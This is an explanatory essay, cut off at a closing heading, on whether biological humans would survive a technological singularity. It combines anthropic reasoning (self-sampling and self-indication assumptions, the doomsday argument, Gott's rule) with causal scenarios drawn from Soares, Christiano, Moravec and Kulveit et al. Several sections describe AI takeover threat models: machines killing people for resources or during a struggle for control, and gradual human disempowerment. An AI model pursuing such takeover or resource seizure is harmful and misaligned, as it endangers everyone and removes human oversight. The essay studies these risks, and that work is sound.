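# Biological civilisations after a technological singularity, and what anthropic reasoning says about future human-like observers

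## What is being asked, and what does the question assume?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than humans and then design machines more intelligent than themselves, so that the gap keeps growing. In a post-singularity civilisation, such machines mainly determine what happens, and the biological founders are far less capable than they are. Nobody knows whether biological people would still exist in such a civilisation. The same doubt applies to any evolved species elsewhere that builds such machines.

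We can investigate this in two ways. The causal question is what a post-singularity civilisation would do to biological life, which depends on its machines' goals, the resources they would need, and whether people would choose to stay as they are. The evidential question is what we can infer from our own position as biological beings who live before any singularity. If nearly all the minds that will ever exist are machines, or live long after the singularity, then we are very unusual, and some philosophers hold that this gives us a reason to doubt that those minds will be so numerous. Inference from one's own existence and place in the world is called anthropic reasoning.

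The two questions are easy to confuse because the answer to each is a probability about the future. Our being early may be evidence about that future, but it neither causes it nor explains how it would come about, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't cause or explain it. Nor does this evidence replace the causal question. Häggström (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, describes one school of anthropic reasoners who start from a probability for what the world is like that ignores who and where they are, then update it on finding themselves in a particular body at a particular place and time. For the future of biological people, that starting probability has to come from answering the causal question.

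### The singularity is a hypothesis

The idea of a technological singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not it brings ever faster thinking or unlimited growth.

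Chalmers spells out the steps. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines results. The conclusion depends heavily on that last condition. The steps also don't specify the size of each gain. If every improvement were half the one before, the sequence would satisfy all the steps and still level off.

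The novelist Vernor Vinge, who named the event, meant something slightly different by it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, reprints his piece from the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. In it he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and said the world beyond it would pass out of our understanding. He was complaining partly as a writer, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between. Taken strictly, Vinge's sense of the word would make the causal question hopeless, since nobody could say what lies beyond the transition. Chalmers's sense leaves open how much we can predict. The difficulty of prediction also helps to explain why the evidential question appeals to people, because counting observers does not require guessing what goals the machines will have.

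*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay from 1993, quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century, which did not happen. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts the mechanism itself. He grants that present systems can improve parts of the machinery they learn with. AlphaEvolve, for instance, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model. But he sees no process that sustains its own improvement without people steering it, and he compares this gap to the one between making a cell's components and making a living cell. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what engineers have demonstrated so far and does not show that such a process is impossible. Claims about post-singularity civilisations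 are therefore conditional on a singularity happening. Someone who gives it a probability of 10% can still ask what would become of biological people if it did.

### Who would count as a human-like observer

Much also depends on whose survival is at issue. The phrase "human-like observers" may cover four kinds of future being:

- unmodified biological humans, with bodies and brains much like ours;
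- altered biological descendants, whom genetic engineering or long evolution has changed;
- digital copies or simulations of humans, which run on computers;
- aliens who evolved elsewhere and whose experience happens to resemble ours.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches one way to make a digital copy of a person in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory* of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book that shaped most later work on anthropic reasoning. Scientists would first catalogue how each type of neuron behaves. They would then take a particular brain apart, map its network of neurons, run it on a powerful computer and connect it to artificial senses and limbs. If the right computation is enough for a mind, the person would continue, with their memories. Klainerman rejects the view that computation is enough. In his opinion, saying that consciousness will "emerge" from a complex enough machine,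 without saying how, is not an explanation.

The line between altered and digital descendants is not sharp either. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers suggests that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core, perhaps by replacing the brain one part at a time. If they did it that way, nobody could say exactly when they stopped being biological.

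Biological observers and human-like observers could each survive without the other. A world of digital copies of humans would have no biological people but perhaps trillions of human-like observers, while a galaxy of evolved but very strange aliens would have many biological observers, none of them like us. A forecast that "we" will disappear is therefore of little use until somebody says which of the four kinds it is about.

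### Bayes' rule and the two urns

The evidential question needs one piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule, which governs how a probability should change when evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is a piece of evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of the hypothesis after you learn the evidence (the posterior) equals the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the probability you gave the hypothesis beforehand (the prior), divided by the overall probability of the evidence. With two rival hypotheses, you get that overall probability by multiplying P(E | H) by P(H) for each and adding the results.

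Bostrom's standard illustration, in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, uses two urns that look the same. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. The other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin settles which urn you get, you draw a ball at random, and it is number 7. Had you got the small urn, the chance of drawing that ball was one in ten; from the large urn it was one in a million. So

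P(small urn | ball 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.999%.

Ball 7 is 100,000 times as probable from the small urn, so drawing it multiplies the odds in favour of that urn by 100,000. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who began by giving the small urn one chance in a million would now give it about 9%, and would still think the large urn more likely.

### From balls to observers

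An observer is a being that has experiences and can reason about its own place in the world. Adult humans are observers and rocks are not, but philosophers dispute whether any machine could be one. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) applies the urn reasoning to observers. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class, which is the set from which you treat yourself as drawn. The doomsday argument is the urn reasoning with your birth rank (your position in the order of all births) in place of the number on the ball, and the total number of births in place of the number of balls in the urn.

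Hardly anyone objects to SSA in an easy case. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, opens with a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. If everyone bets on blue, ninety win. Bostrom adds that counting winners is not enough, because a rule that listed the right colour for each prisoner by name would win every bet, but no prisoner has the information to tell that rule from the many wrong ones. His better argument is that if all the prisoners hold the same degree of belief, only 90% prevents a bookmaker from arranging bets that are certain to lose them money as a group.

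The number of prisoners there is fixed. Difficulties arise when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as hypotheses about the far future do. In Bostrom's test case, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man knows the set-up. You wake up as one of them. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails, first in the dark and then after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black?

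Under SSA, you start with a probability of 1/2 for tails because the coin is fair. Black was certain on tails but had a probability of 1/2 on heads, since you were equally likely to be either man. Bayes' rule then gives tails a probability of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence counts in favour of a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. Two people wake in the dark if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so before the lights come on you should give heads a probability of 2/3 and tails 1/3. After you see the black beard, the probability of tails becomes (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 1/2. Bostrom introduced SIA as an addition to SSA, but writers since have mostly used the name for the two together.

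| Rule | Confidence in tails, in the dark | Confidence in tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Even though the coin is fair, your confidence in heads cannot be 1/2 both before and after you learn your beard's colour. A white beard would have proved heads, so a black one has to lower your confidence in heads. A supporter of SIA may finish at 1/2, but only by starting above 1/2.

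The black-bearded man exists however the coin lands. Under SSA, learning that you are him is a reason to believe in the smaller world, but under SIA the larger world starts out more probable, which exactly cancels that reason. Present-day humans are in a similar position, since we exist whether or not enormous numbers of observers come after us. Both rules have consequences that their critics find hard to believe, and neither is generally accepted.

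### What goes into the reference class

Bostrom then varies the case so that on heads the second room contains a rock, and you learn that you are the man in the first room. You could not have found yourself to be the rock, so you were certain to be the man whichever way the coin landed, and under SSA your confidence in tails stays at 1/2. If the second room contained another man instead of the rock, your confidence would be 2/3, so the answer depends on what is in a room you know you are not in.

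With an intelligent machine there, the answer is 2/3 if the machine belongs to your reference class and 1/2 if it does not. Bostrom lists superintelligent computers and "posthumans" among the borderline cases, along with chimpanzees and Neanderthals, and the thought experiments do not settle whether they belong. This is a serious gap because the future population may consist mostly of machines.

Under SIA, the answer doesn't depend on who counts as an observer. Crisford explains why in *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, an essay for a mathematics-writing competition. Suppose Bob has a broader idea of an observer than you do, and on some hypothesis he counts twice as many. SIA doubles the weight he gives that hypothesis, but the chance that he would be this particular observer is halved, so the two changes cancel. In the two-room case, the answer is 1/2 whether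 the other room holds a man, a machine or a rock.

The strong self-sampling assumption, or SSSA, applies the sampling rule to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of to whole observers. In Bostrom's example, the only man who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, with such severe amnesia that he cannot tell how long he has been anywhere. SSA gives him no way to estimate which room he is in, because he already knows which observer he is. Under SSSA he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room, since he spends two thirds of his observer-moments there. The result is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, provided that all are equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring that length by the amount of experience rather than by the clock. If so, a digital mind running at double speed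 would have twice as many observer-moments per hour, and a modest number of fast computers could produce more of them than a large biological population.

### What "as if a random sample" means

One objection to treating people as random samples is that no random process assigned us to our century. A person with your parents and your genes could hardly have been born in the year 5000. George Sowers made a version of this objection to the doomsday argument. He wrote that in real random sampling, every result must be equally probable whenever someone takes a sample, whereas only a person living now can have a birth rank like ours.

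In reply, Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, agrees that no such sampling takes place. No "time-traveling quantum stork" hands observers out across history. SSA is a rule about credence, which is to say degree of belief, and he writes it as a formula. With slightly different letters it runs:

Cr(I have F | a share p of my reference class has F) = p

The prisoner example shows that this can be sensible even if nobody was assigned a cell at random. The prisoners may have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, and the laws of physics may have determined who is in which cell. As long as a prisoner does not know those laws or cannot work out what they imply, 90% is still the right confidence in blue, because the randomness describes the prisoner's ignorance.

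Bostrom responds to the point about time by enlarging the coin-toss case. The machine now creates ten people in numbered cells on tails and a hundred on heads. Under SSA, someone who learns that their cell is among the first ten should assign tails a probability of 10/11. Bostrom then has the machine create the people one per day, each dying before the next appears, so that only the person alive on the seventh day can be in cell 7. This is the link between time and position that Sowers objected to. But a person who knows neither the date nor the cell number cannot use that link, so Bostrom sees no reason for the answer to change.

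This answers Sowers's argument but leaves a harder problem. The people in the cells start out not knowing their numbers and then learn them, while we have always known roughly where we are in human history. Bostrom finds it hard to see why the order in which we get evidence should matter once we have all of it. Yet in *The Doomsday Argument* he admits that nobody has described a satisfactory situation in which we would know everything relevant that we now know except our birth rank. A person can decline to reason from that imagined ignorance without making a mistake in arithmetic.

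## What could happen to biological people once machines run civilisation?

Anthropic reasoning needs starting probabilities, so we first ask how a singularity could affect biological people. They could go extinct. They could lose their work, then their political power, and eventually the land and energy they live on. The machines could look after people, or leave them alone, while running everything else. Or people could give up their biological bodies and become machines themselves. One of these outcomes can lead to another, so a forecast of any of them needs a date. For example, a population that has lost its land may die out, and a protected one may convert itself into machines over a few generations.

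### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

People use "the end of humanity" for very different events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three. In human extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a working civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may still be numerous and well off, but they have lost all real influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic way of regaining it.

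A disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of today's eight billion or so people, about eight million would remain, which is probably more than were alive at any time before farming. The survivors would live in many different places, some already with little technology, and they could adapt. An argument for extinction must therefore include a mechanism that reaches everybody the first disaster missed. Failures of power grids and food supplies are not enough, because the people who survive them are mostly those who depended least on those systems. Something would have to keep pursuing the survivors, or the planet would have to become unable to support them.

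With a formula adapted from the one Sienicki and Sienicki use for all three outcomes together, the probability of extinction splits into two parts:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(nobody survives | catastrophe) + P(extinction without a catastrophe)

Someone who gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 20% probability, and such a catastrophe a 10% chance of leaving no survivors, gets 2% for the first part. The second part covers slow processes, and anyone who leaves it out needs to argue that it is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures of their own for either part.

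### Why indifferent machines might kill everybody

Machines might kill biological people by taking the Earth's resources for their own use. Nate Soares makes this case in the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers a machine that is indifferent to people. Whatever its goal, more matter and energy will help it do more, or do it sooner. The Sun gives off far more energy than living things contain, but the machine can collect both, so it gains energy by collecting the biosphere as long as doing so yields more than it uses.

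Even if the machines left the Earth's surface alone, they could still kill its inhabitants by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of the Sun's light. Without that light, the Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligent machine could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks the machine would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from AI, disagrees in the discussion below the essay. He estimates that an advanced machine civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, fear of a rival gives the machines a reason to kill people only in the early period, when the machines are still weak.

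Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell steeply once cars could do their work, and most of the remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them. He thinks people would survive for the same reason, if the machines happened to like them.

This argument assumes that the machines always have a use for more resources, that nothing in their goals favours people, and that they can take what they want without heavy losses. Some critics question the first assumption and imagine a machine that takes a few gigawatts and stops. Supporters reply that companies would regard such a machine as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that one ambitious machine among many modest ones would be enough for the argument to hold. Soares says the essay does not try to prove the second assumption. He shows what would follow if machines were indifferent to people, but whether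 they would be is a separate dispute.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

An obvious reply to Soares is that the Earth is tiny. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres at a distance of 149.6 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads out evenly over a sphere, so the Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

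A civilisation that captured all the Sun's light except the part that falls on the Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total. At about 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet, although growing their food takes much more.

The machines may also want the Sun's mass, not just its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that the speed of the best possible computer is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in the form of mass. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore take the Sun apart, and the Earth would then need another source of light.

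Even so, lighting the Earth would take little fuel. Fusing about nine million tonnes of hydrogen a year would replace all the sunlight that now reaches it, and five billion years of this would use up about two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's mass. Leaving the Earth's rock and metal unused would mean forgoing more material, but still only three millionths of the Sun's mass. That would be an even smaller share of the civilisation's resources if it had other stars.

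Keeping people alive would also slow the machines down, because building as fast as possible would probably overheat or pollute the Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is a more likely way for people to die than a shell around the Sun. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the machines by about a month, and that to spare humanity they would give up between a trillionth and a billionth of everything they could eventually have. These guesses would have to be too low by a factor of thousands before the loss looked large.

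### Whether the machines would have a reason to pay

The size of the solar system does not protect us from a wholly indifferent machine, because being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. For a person with $100 billion, 4.5 parts in ten billion is $45, and that person will not send $45 to a particular stranger merely because they can afford it.

But people with $100 billion often give away far more than $45. Christiano argues that when giving takes such a small share of one's resources, even a very slight preference is enough to motivate it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he notes that most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, on avoiding the deaths of people they hardly care about, or on respecting gods whose existence they doubt. He can think of many ways a machine might come to care a little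 about the civilisation that built it.

Slight preferences can also work against us. Christiano says humanity could die because a machine wants the Earth in particular as the site of a giant data centre, is too impatient to wait a month, or just dislikes people.

Soares is pessimistic about slight concern for another reason. He thinks giving a machine even a little concern of the right kind is nearly as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is getting a machine to want what its makers intend. He considers it moderately likely that a machine would care slightly about something *like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them and not preserve the originals. He compares this to people who preserve a wilderness but change it so that the animals no longer suffer. Both men are guessing at the psychology of machines that don't exist, but the calculation about sunlight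 does show that the outcome depends much more on what the machines want than on how scarce resources are.

Trade is a second possible reason. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain by trading even if one of them is worse at producing everything. This assumes that both parties go on existing. Suppose a field can either feed a worker whose labour is worth 3 units a day to the machines or hold equipment that produces 50. The machines gain 3 by trading and 50 by taking the field, so the worker is safe only if they would lose more than 47 by taking it. They would lose something by fighting, and also by gaining a reputation for seizing property, if there are other machines whose trust they need. Both losses would be largest early on, while people can still resist and no single machine is in charge.

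Machines might also spare people out of caution, in case something more powerful is watching. The watcher could be an older civilisation that they will meet later, or the operators of a simulation built to test them. If sparing people uses a billionth of a machine's resources, and offending the watcher would make it lose a tenth of them, then sparing people is worthwhile when the probability of a watcher exceeds one in a hundred million. Christiano suggests that people could create this doubt deliberately, by simulating machines that wrongly believe they have won and rewarding those that behave kindly.

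Soares also mentions evidential cooperation, the idea that a machine's choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose, so each has a reason to give some weight to what the others value. He says this has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely.

All such reasoning has the problem that a machine can imagine watchers with any tastes, including some who would reward it for using every atom. Caution protects people only if watchers who favour mercy are more probable than watchers who oppose it. There is some reason to think they are, because evolved species that build machines presumably want to survive them. Soares grants that a machine might plausibly record human brains and sell the records to aliens. That would preserve something of us but leave no biological people alive.

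### The danger of a struggle for control

All these calculations compare the Earth with the resources of a civilisation that already has the whole Sun. During a struggle for control, nobody would have the Sun yet, and the fight would be over power stations, mines and factories on Earth, most of which people would still be using. Christiano considers such a struggle the most likely way for humanity to die after machines take over. If several powerful systems are competing, moving a few days faster gains them nothing as a group but can give one of them a much larger share. Systems that are still weak may also kill people to carry out threats, or because they have no other sure way to stop people from fighting back.

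Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another commenter on the same essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover by machines with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that a disaster on that scale would kill everyone. Together, these imply a one-in-three chance that such a takeover would cause extinction. The commenter later added that both mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as rough, similarly concludes that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely.

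Soares expects less fighting because he thinks one machine could quickly gain a decisive advantage, but he is no more hopeful, since in his account the winner kills everyone anyway. The length of the struggle matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the winner would probably spare people.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of their civilisation without any machine trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and boycotting. They think a more important reason is that these institutions cannot function without human work and human minds. We tend to overlook this protection because we have never been without it.

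In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If machines did that work better and more cheaply, much of that money would stop going to workers. A company that required people to check every decision would lose business to companies that did not. The expectation of being replaced could itself speed up the shift to machines, because few people will spend years training for a job they think a machine is about to take.

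Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most citizens must obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education about two generations before the countries became democracies. A state funded by taxes from machine companies and defended by machines would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It might still hold elections, but voters could no longer back up their demands by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight.

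Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the people who hold it has usually died out with them, but machines can maintain and spread one after its followers are gone. These losses reinforce one another. For example, citizens might use the state to protect their wages, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion.

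The harm to people depends on whether they lose only their share of wealth and power or their livelihoods too. Suppose total human income doubles while the economy grows a thousandfold. People are twice as rich, but their share of all income has fallen from nearly 100% to 0.2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it might look like a golden age.

In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. Machines would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and people with only 0.2% of all income between them could easily be outbid, even while entertainment and medicine became very cheap. This could also lead to extinction, because high prices could affect people who would survive any single disaster. Owning land would protect people from high prices only as long as courts and police enforced their ownership.

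In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, the roboticist Moravec (1995) argued that because robots do not buy things, the companies that own them would pile up goods that nobody could afford. He expected voters to solve this by taxing the companies and paying everybody a pension, with the retirement age gradually falling towards zero. That would work if voters acted while governments still depended on them. But they might wait until machines had replaced them as workers and soldiers, when the vote would be their only remaining power.

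Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of the ways societies respond to threats. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so their society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Expectations can also change the outcome. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect machines to take their jobs may organise, strike or change the law before the machines can take them.

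Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and predicting one may itself provoke resistance that prevents it. But that resistance could fail. He expects that fear of a technological singularity could itself cause a social upheaval, and he doesn't claim that it would end well for people. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but conclude only that people might not. Resistance has the best chance while economies still need human labour, but the harm may not be obvious by then.

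### A protected Earth

Moravec also gives one of the more detailed pictures of biological people continuing to live alongside machines. He expected robots to reason as well as people between 2030 and 2040. In the society he expected to take shape by about 2050, machine-run companies do all the work. Only humans vote, and they mostly vote to protect their pensions. The companies obey the law because their designers have built it into their goals. These built-in laws also require companies to act together against any company that becomes dangerous, and to split up if they grow too large.

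People may improve their health, strength and intelligence within broadly human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must leave the Earth and give up their pension, vote and legal standing as a human. In return they get enough money to set up a home in space.

The plan's weakness is what happens beyond the Earth. Former humans and abandoned companies, which Moravec calls "Exes", redesign themselves as they please and compete, and they may absorb neighbours that fall behind. He hopes that most would stay decent, partly because long-lived beings need others to trust them. But as they improve, they turn matter into ever better computers, in a wave that eventually spreads at nearly the speed of light. The robots that guard the Earth cannot stop the wave, and it takes in the Earth along with any living planets elsewhere. In Moravec's account, biological humanity has a long retirement, after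 which it survives at best as a simulation.

A protector that held most of a large civilisation's resources could keep the Earth safe for a very long time, because guarding it would take only a small share of them. Moravec's guards fail because they are conservative and slow while everything around them grows. Permanent preservation would need either one dominant power that wants it, or an agreement among many powers that none of them would gain by breaking. The goals of whoever is in power would also have to stay the same through a long series of redesigns.

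### Turning into something else

Biological people could also disappear by choice. Moravec describes a gradual route. People first use remote-controlled robot bodies and simulated worlds, then rely on them more as their own bodies age, until only the brain is left on life support. As parts of the brain fail, doctors replace them with electronic ones, until nothing biological remains. People might also give up their biology to keep up with machines, as Chalmers has suggested.

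Whether the person survives this is one of the hardest questions in the subject, and Chalmers set out the two opposing arguments in *The Singularity* (2010). In the argument for survival, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, then another 1% every month. He is surely the same man after the first operation, and no later operation seems large enough to replace him with someone else. After a hundred months his whole brain is electronic, but if each operation preserved him, he is still the same man.

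Suppose instead that a scanner copies the man's brain without harming it, and the copy starts running on a computer. The man gets up and walks away, so the copy seems to be somebody else. If the scanner had destroyed his brain, the copy would have been exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him. On this argument, people who upload themselves by destructive scanning die, and the upload is only a very good copy.

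Chalmers doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but he writes that he would be happy to upload himself if he could do it gradually. That is a reasonable choice for someone who is unsure, but it doesn't explain why speed should matter so much. If a hundred small replacements preserve a person when made gradually, it isn't obvious why making them all in one afternoon would kill him.

Moravec takes the simpler view that a person is a pattern, which can move from one machine to another as a program does. But he also suggests that voters might allow someone to emigrate to space and leave a copy on Earth, with the copy's psychology adjusted so that it prefers to stay. This is a problem for his view, because both would remember being the same person, yet one could be happy while the other was in pain, so they cannot be a single individual. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, conclude that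 we should not care about strict identity, and that having someone continue your memories and plans may be about as good as surviving.

All this assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If Klainerman is right that computation is not enough for a mind, a population that uploaded itself would go extinct without knowing it, and everyone who talked to the uploads would think the procedure had worked.

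Conversion also complicates the definition of extinction. If everybody uploaded, no *Homo sapiens* would remain, even if nobody had died against their will. Sienicki and Sienicki count biological extinction as a catastrophe because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to classify it differently.

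Counting observer-moments raises a similar problem. Suppose a woman lives 50 years in a body and then has 5,000 years of experience as an upload. About 1% of her observer-moments are biological if we classify them by what her mind runs on, but all of them are if we classify them by her origin, provided that the upload is still her. On the hardware Moravec imagined, which would fit a year of thought into one second, she would have those 5,000 years of experience in less than an hour and a half.

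The word "biological" is best kept for moments that a living brain produces. If it covered everything with a biological origin, it would be hard to know where to stop. A copy that starts with the woman's memories has a biological past of a kind. So, more distantly, does a new mind that the copy designs, and so does any machine that people have built. The woman's first years as an upload would not be biological, but they would probably be human-like. After thousands of years of alterations, her experiences might no longer be human-like.

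### What experts think the chances are

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to near certainty, and often concern different events. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Half of those asked gave 5% or less, and the average was 14.4%. The question might also cover a future in which people live comfortably but have no say in anything, so the figures do not show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was. The figures are also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since.

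In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting ordinary political and economic events.

Besides Christiano, prominent people who have given their own figures include Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there; and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta.

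| Who | Date | What the estimate is of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Most people dying within ten years of the building of AI that makes human labour obsolete | about 20% |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | "Doom", which he called less likely than a deadly asteroid | below 0.01% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | over 10% |

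Only Hubinger's figure is plainly about extinction. Amodei's could cover any of the bad outcomes in this section, and perhaps a few others.

Most of these estimates include the chance that no singularity happens in the period, so the probability of extinction given a singularity can be much higher. For example, if someone thinks that extinction from AI this century has a probability of 5%, that it could only follow a singularity, and that a singularity has a probability of 25%, they must give extinction a probability of 20% if a singularity happens. Klainerman regards predictions that AI will soon kill everybody as irresponsible, but his doubts about self-improving machines are mainly about whether a singularity will happen, not whether one would lead to extinction.

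*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces experts' disagreements about existential risk mainly to their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and seldom to values or present facts. The study used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests had expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When pessimistic conclusions were paired with optimistic ones from other speakers, 82% of the pairs were contradictory.

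Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers disaster almost certain. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present AI can do, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people would get a chance to recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of one podcast, who are not a fair sample of experts, and did not judge whose reasoning was sound.

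## Does our early place in history suggest that humanity will end soon?

Experts estimate the risk of extinction from its possible causes. Supporters of the doomsday argument say these estimates are too low, whatever the causes, because a long and populous future would put us among the first tiny fraction of all the people who will ever live.

According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the argument but didn't publish it. The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from another physicist, Frank Tipler, and in 1989 was the first to set it out clearly in print. The physicist H. B. Nielsen seems to have had the idea in the 1980s, perhaps also through Tipler. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found it on his own and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Gott and Leslie do different calculations, and some objections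 defeat Gott's but not Leslie's.

### Gott and the Berlin Wall

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Since there was nothing special about the timing of his trip, he assumed that he was equally likely to be visiting at any point in the Wall's existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

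The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. If f is the fraction of a thing's life that has passed, then

future / past = (1 − f) / f

Gott assumes with 95% confidence that f, the fraction of our species' lifetime that has already passed, is in the middle 95% of its range, between 1/40 and 39/40. If f is 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if f is 39/40, it is 1/39 as long. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. Its total lifetime would then be between 0.2 million and 8 million years, which Gott noted is similar to that of other species.

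These numbers are not very alarming, but they are based on the assumption that we live at a random time. Because the population has grown so much, a randomly chosen human is likely to live late in the history of the species so far. Bostrom therefore measures history in births. If about 60 billion people have been born, Gott's rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births to come. At the present rate of about 140 million births a year, those births would take between 11 and 17,000 years.

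So the same rule gives two very different forecasts for the same species. They can't both be right, because a random place in the order of births is not a random place in time. Anyone who relies on SSA has to use birth order, because SSA treats us as a random sample of people, not years.

Counting births also makes a large future look very improbable. Under Gott's rule, the chance that future births will number at least Y times past births is 1/(1 + Y). Settling the galaxy would probably mean at least a billion times as many future people as past people, so Gott gave it a probability of about one in a billion.

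### What Gott's rule leaves out

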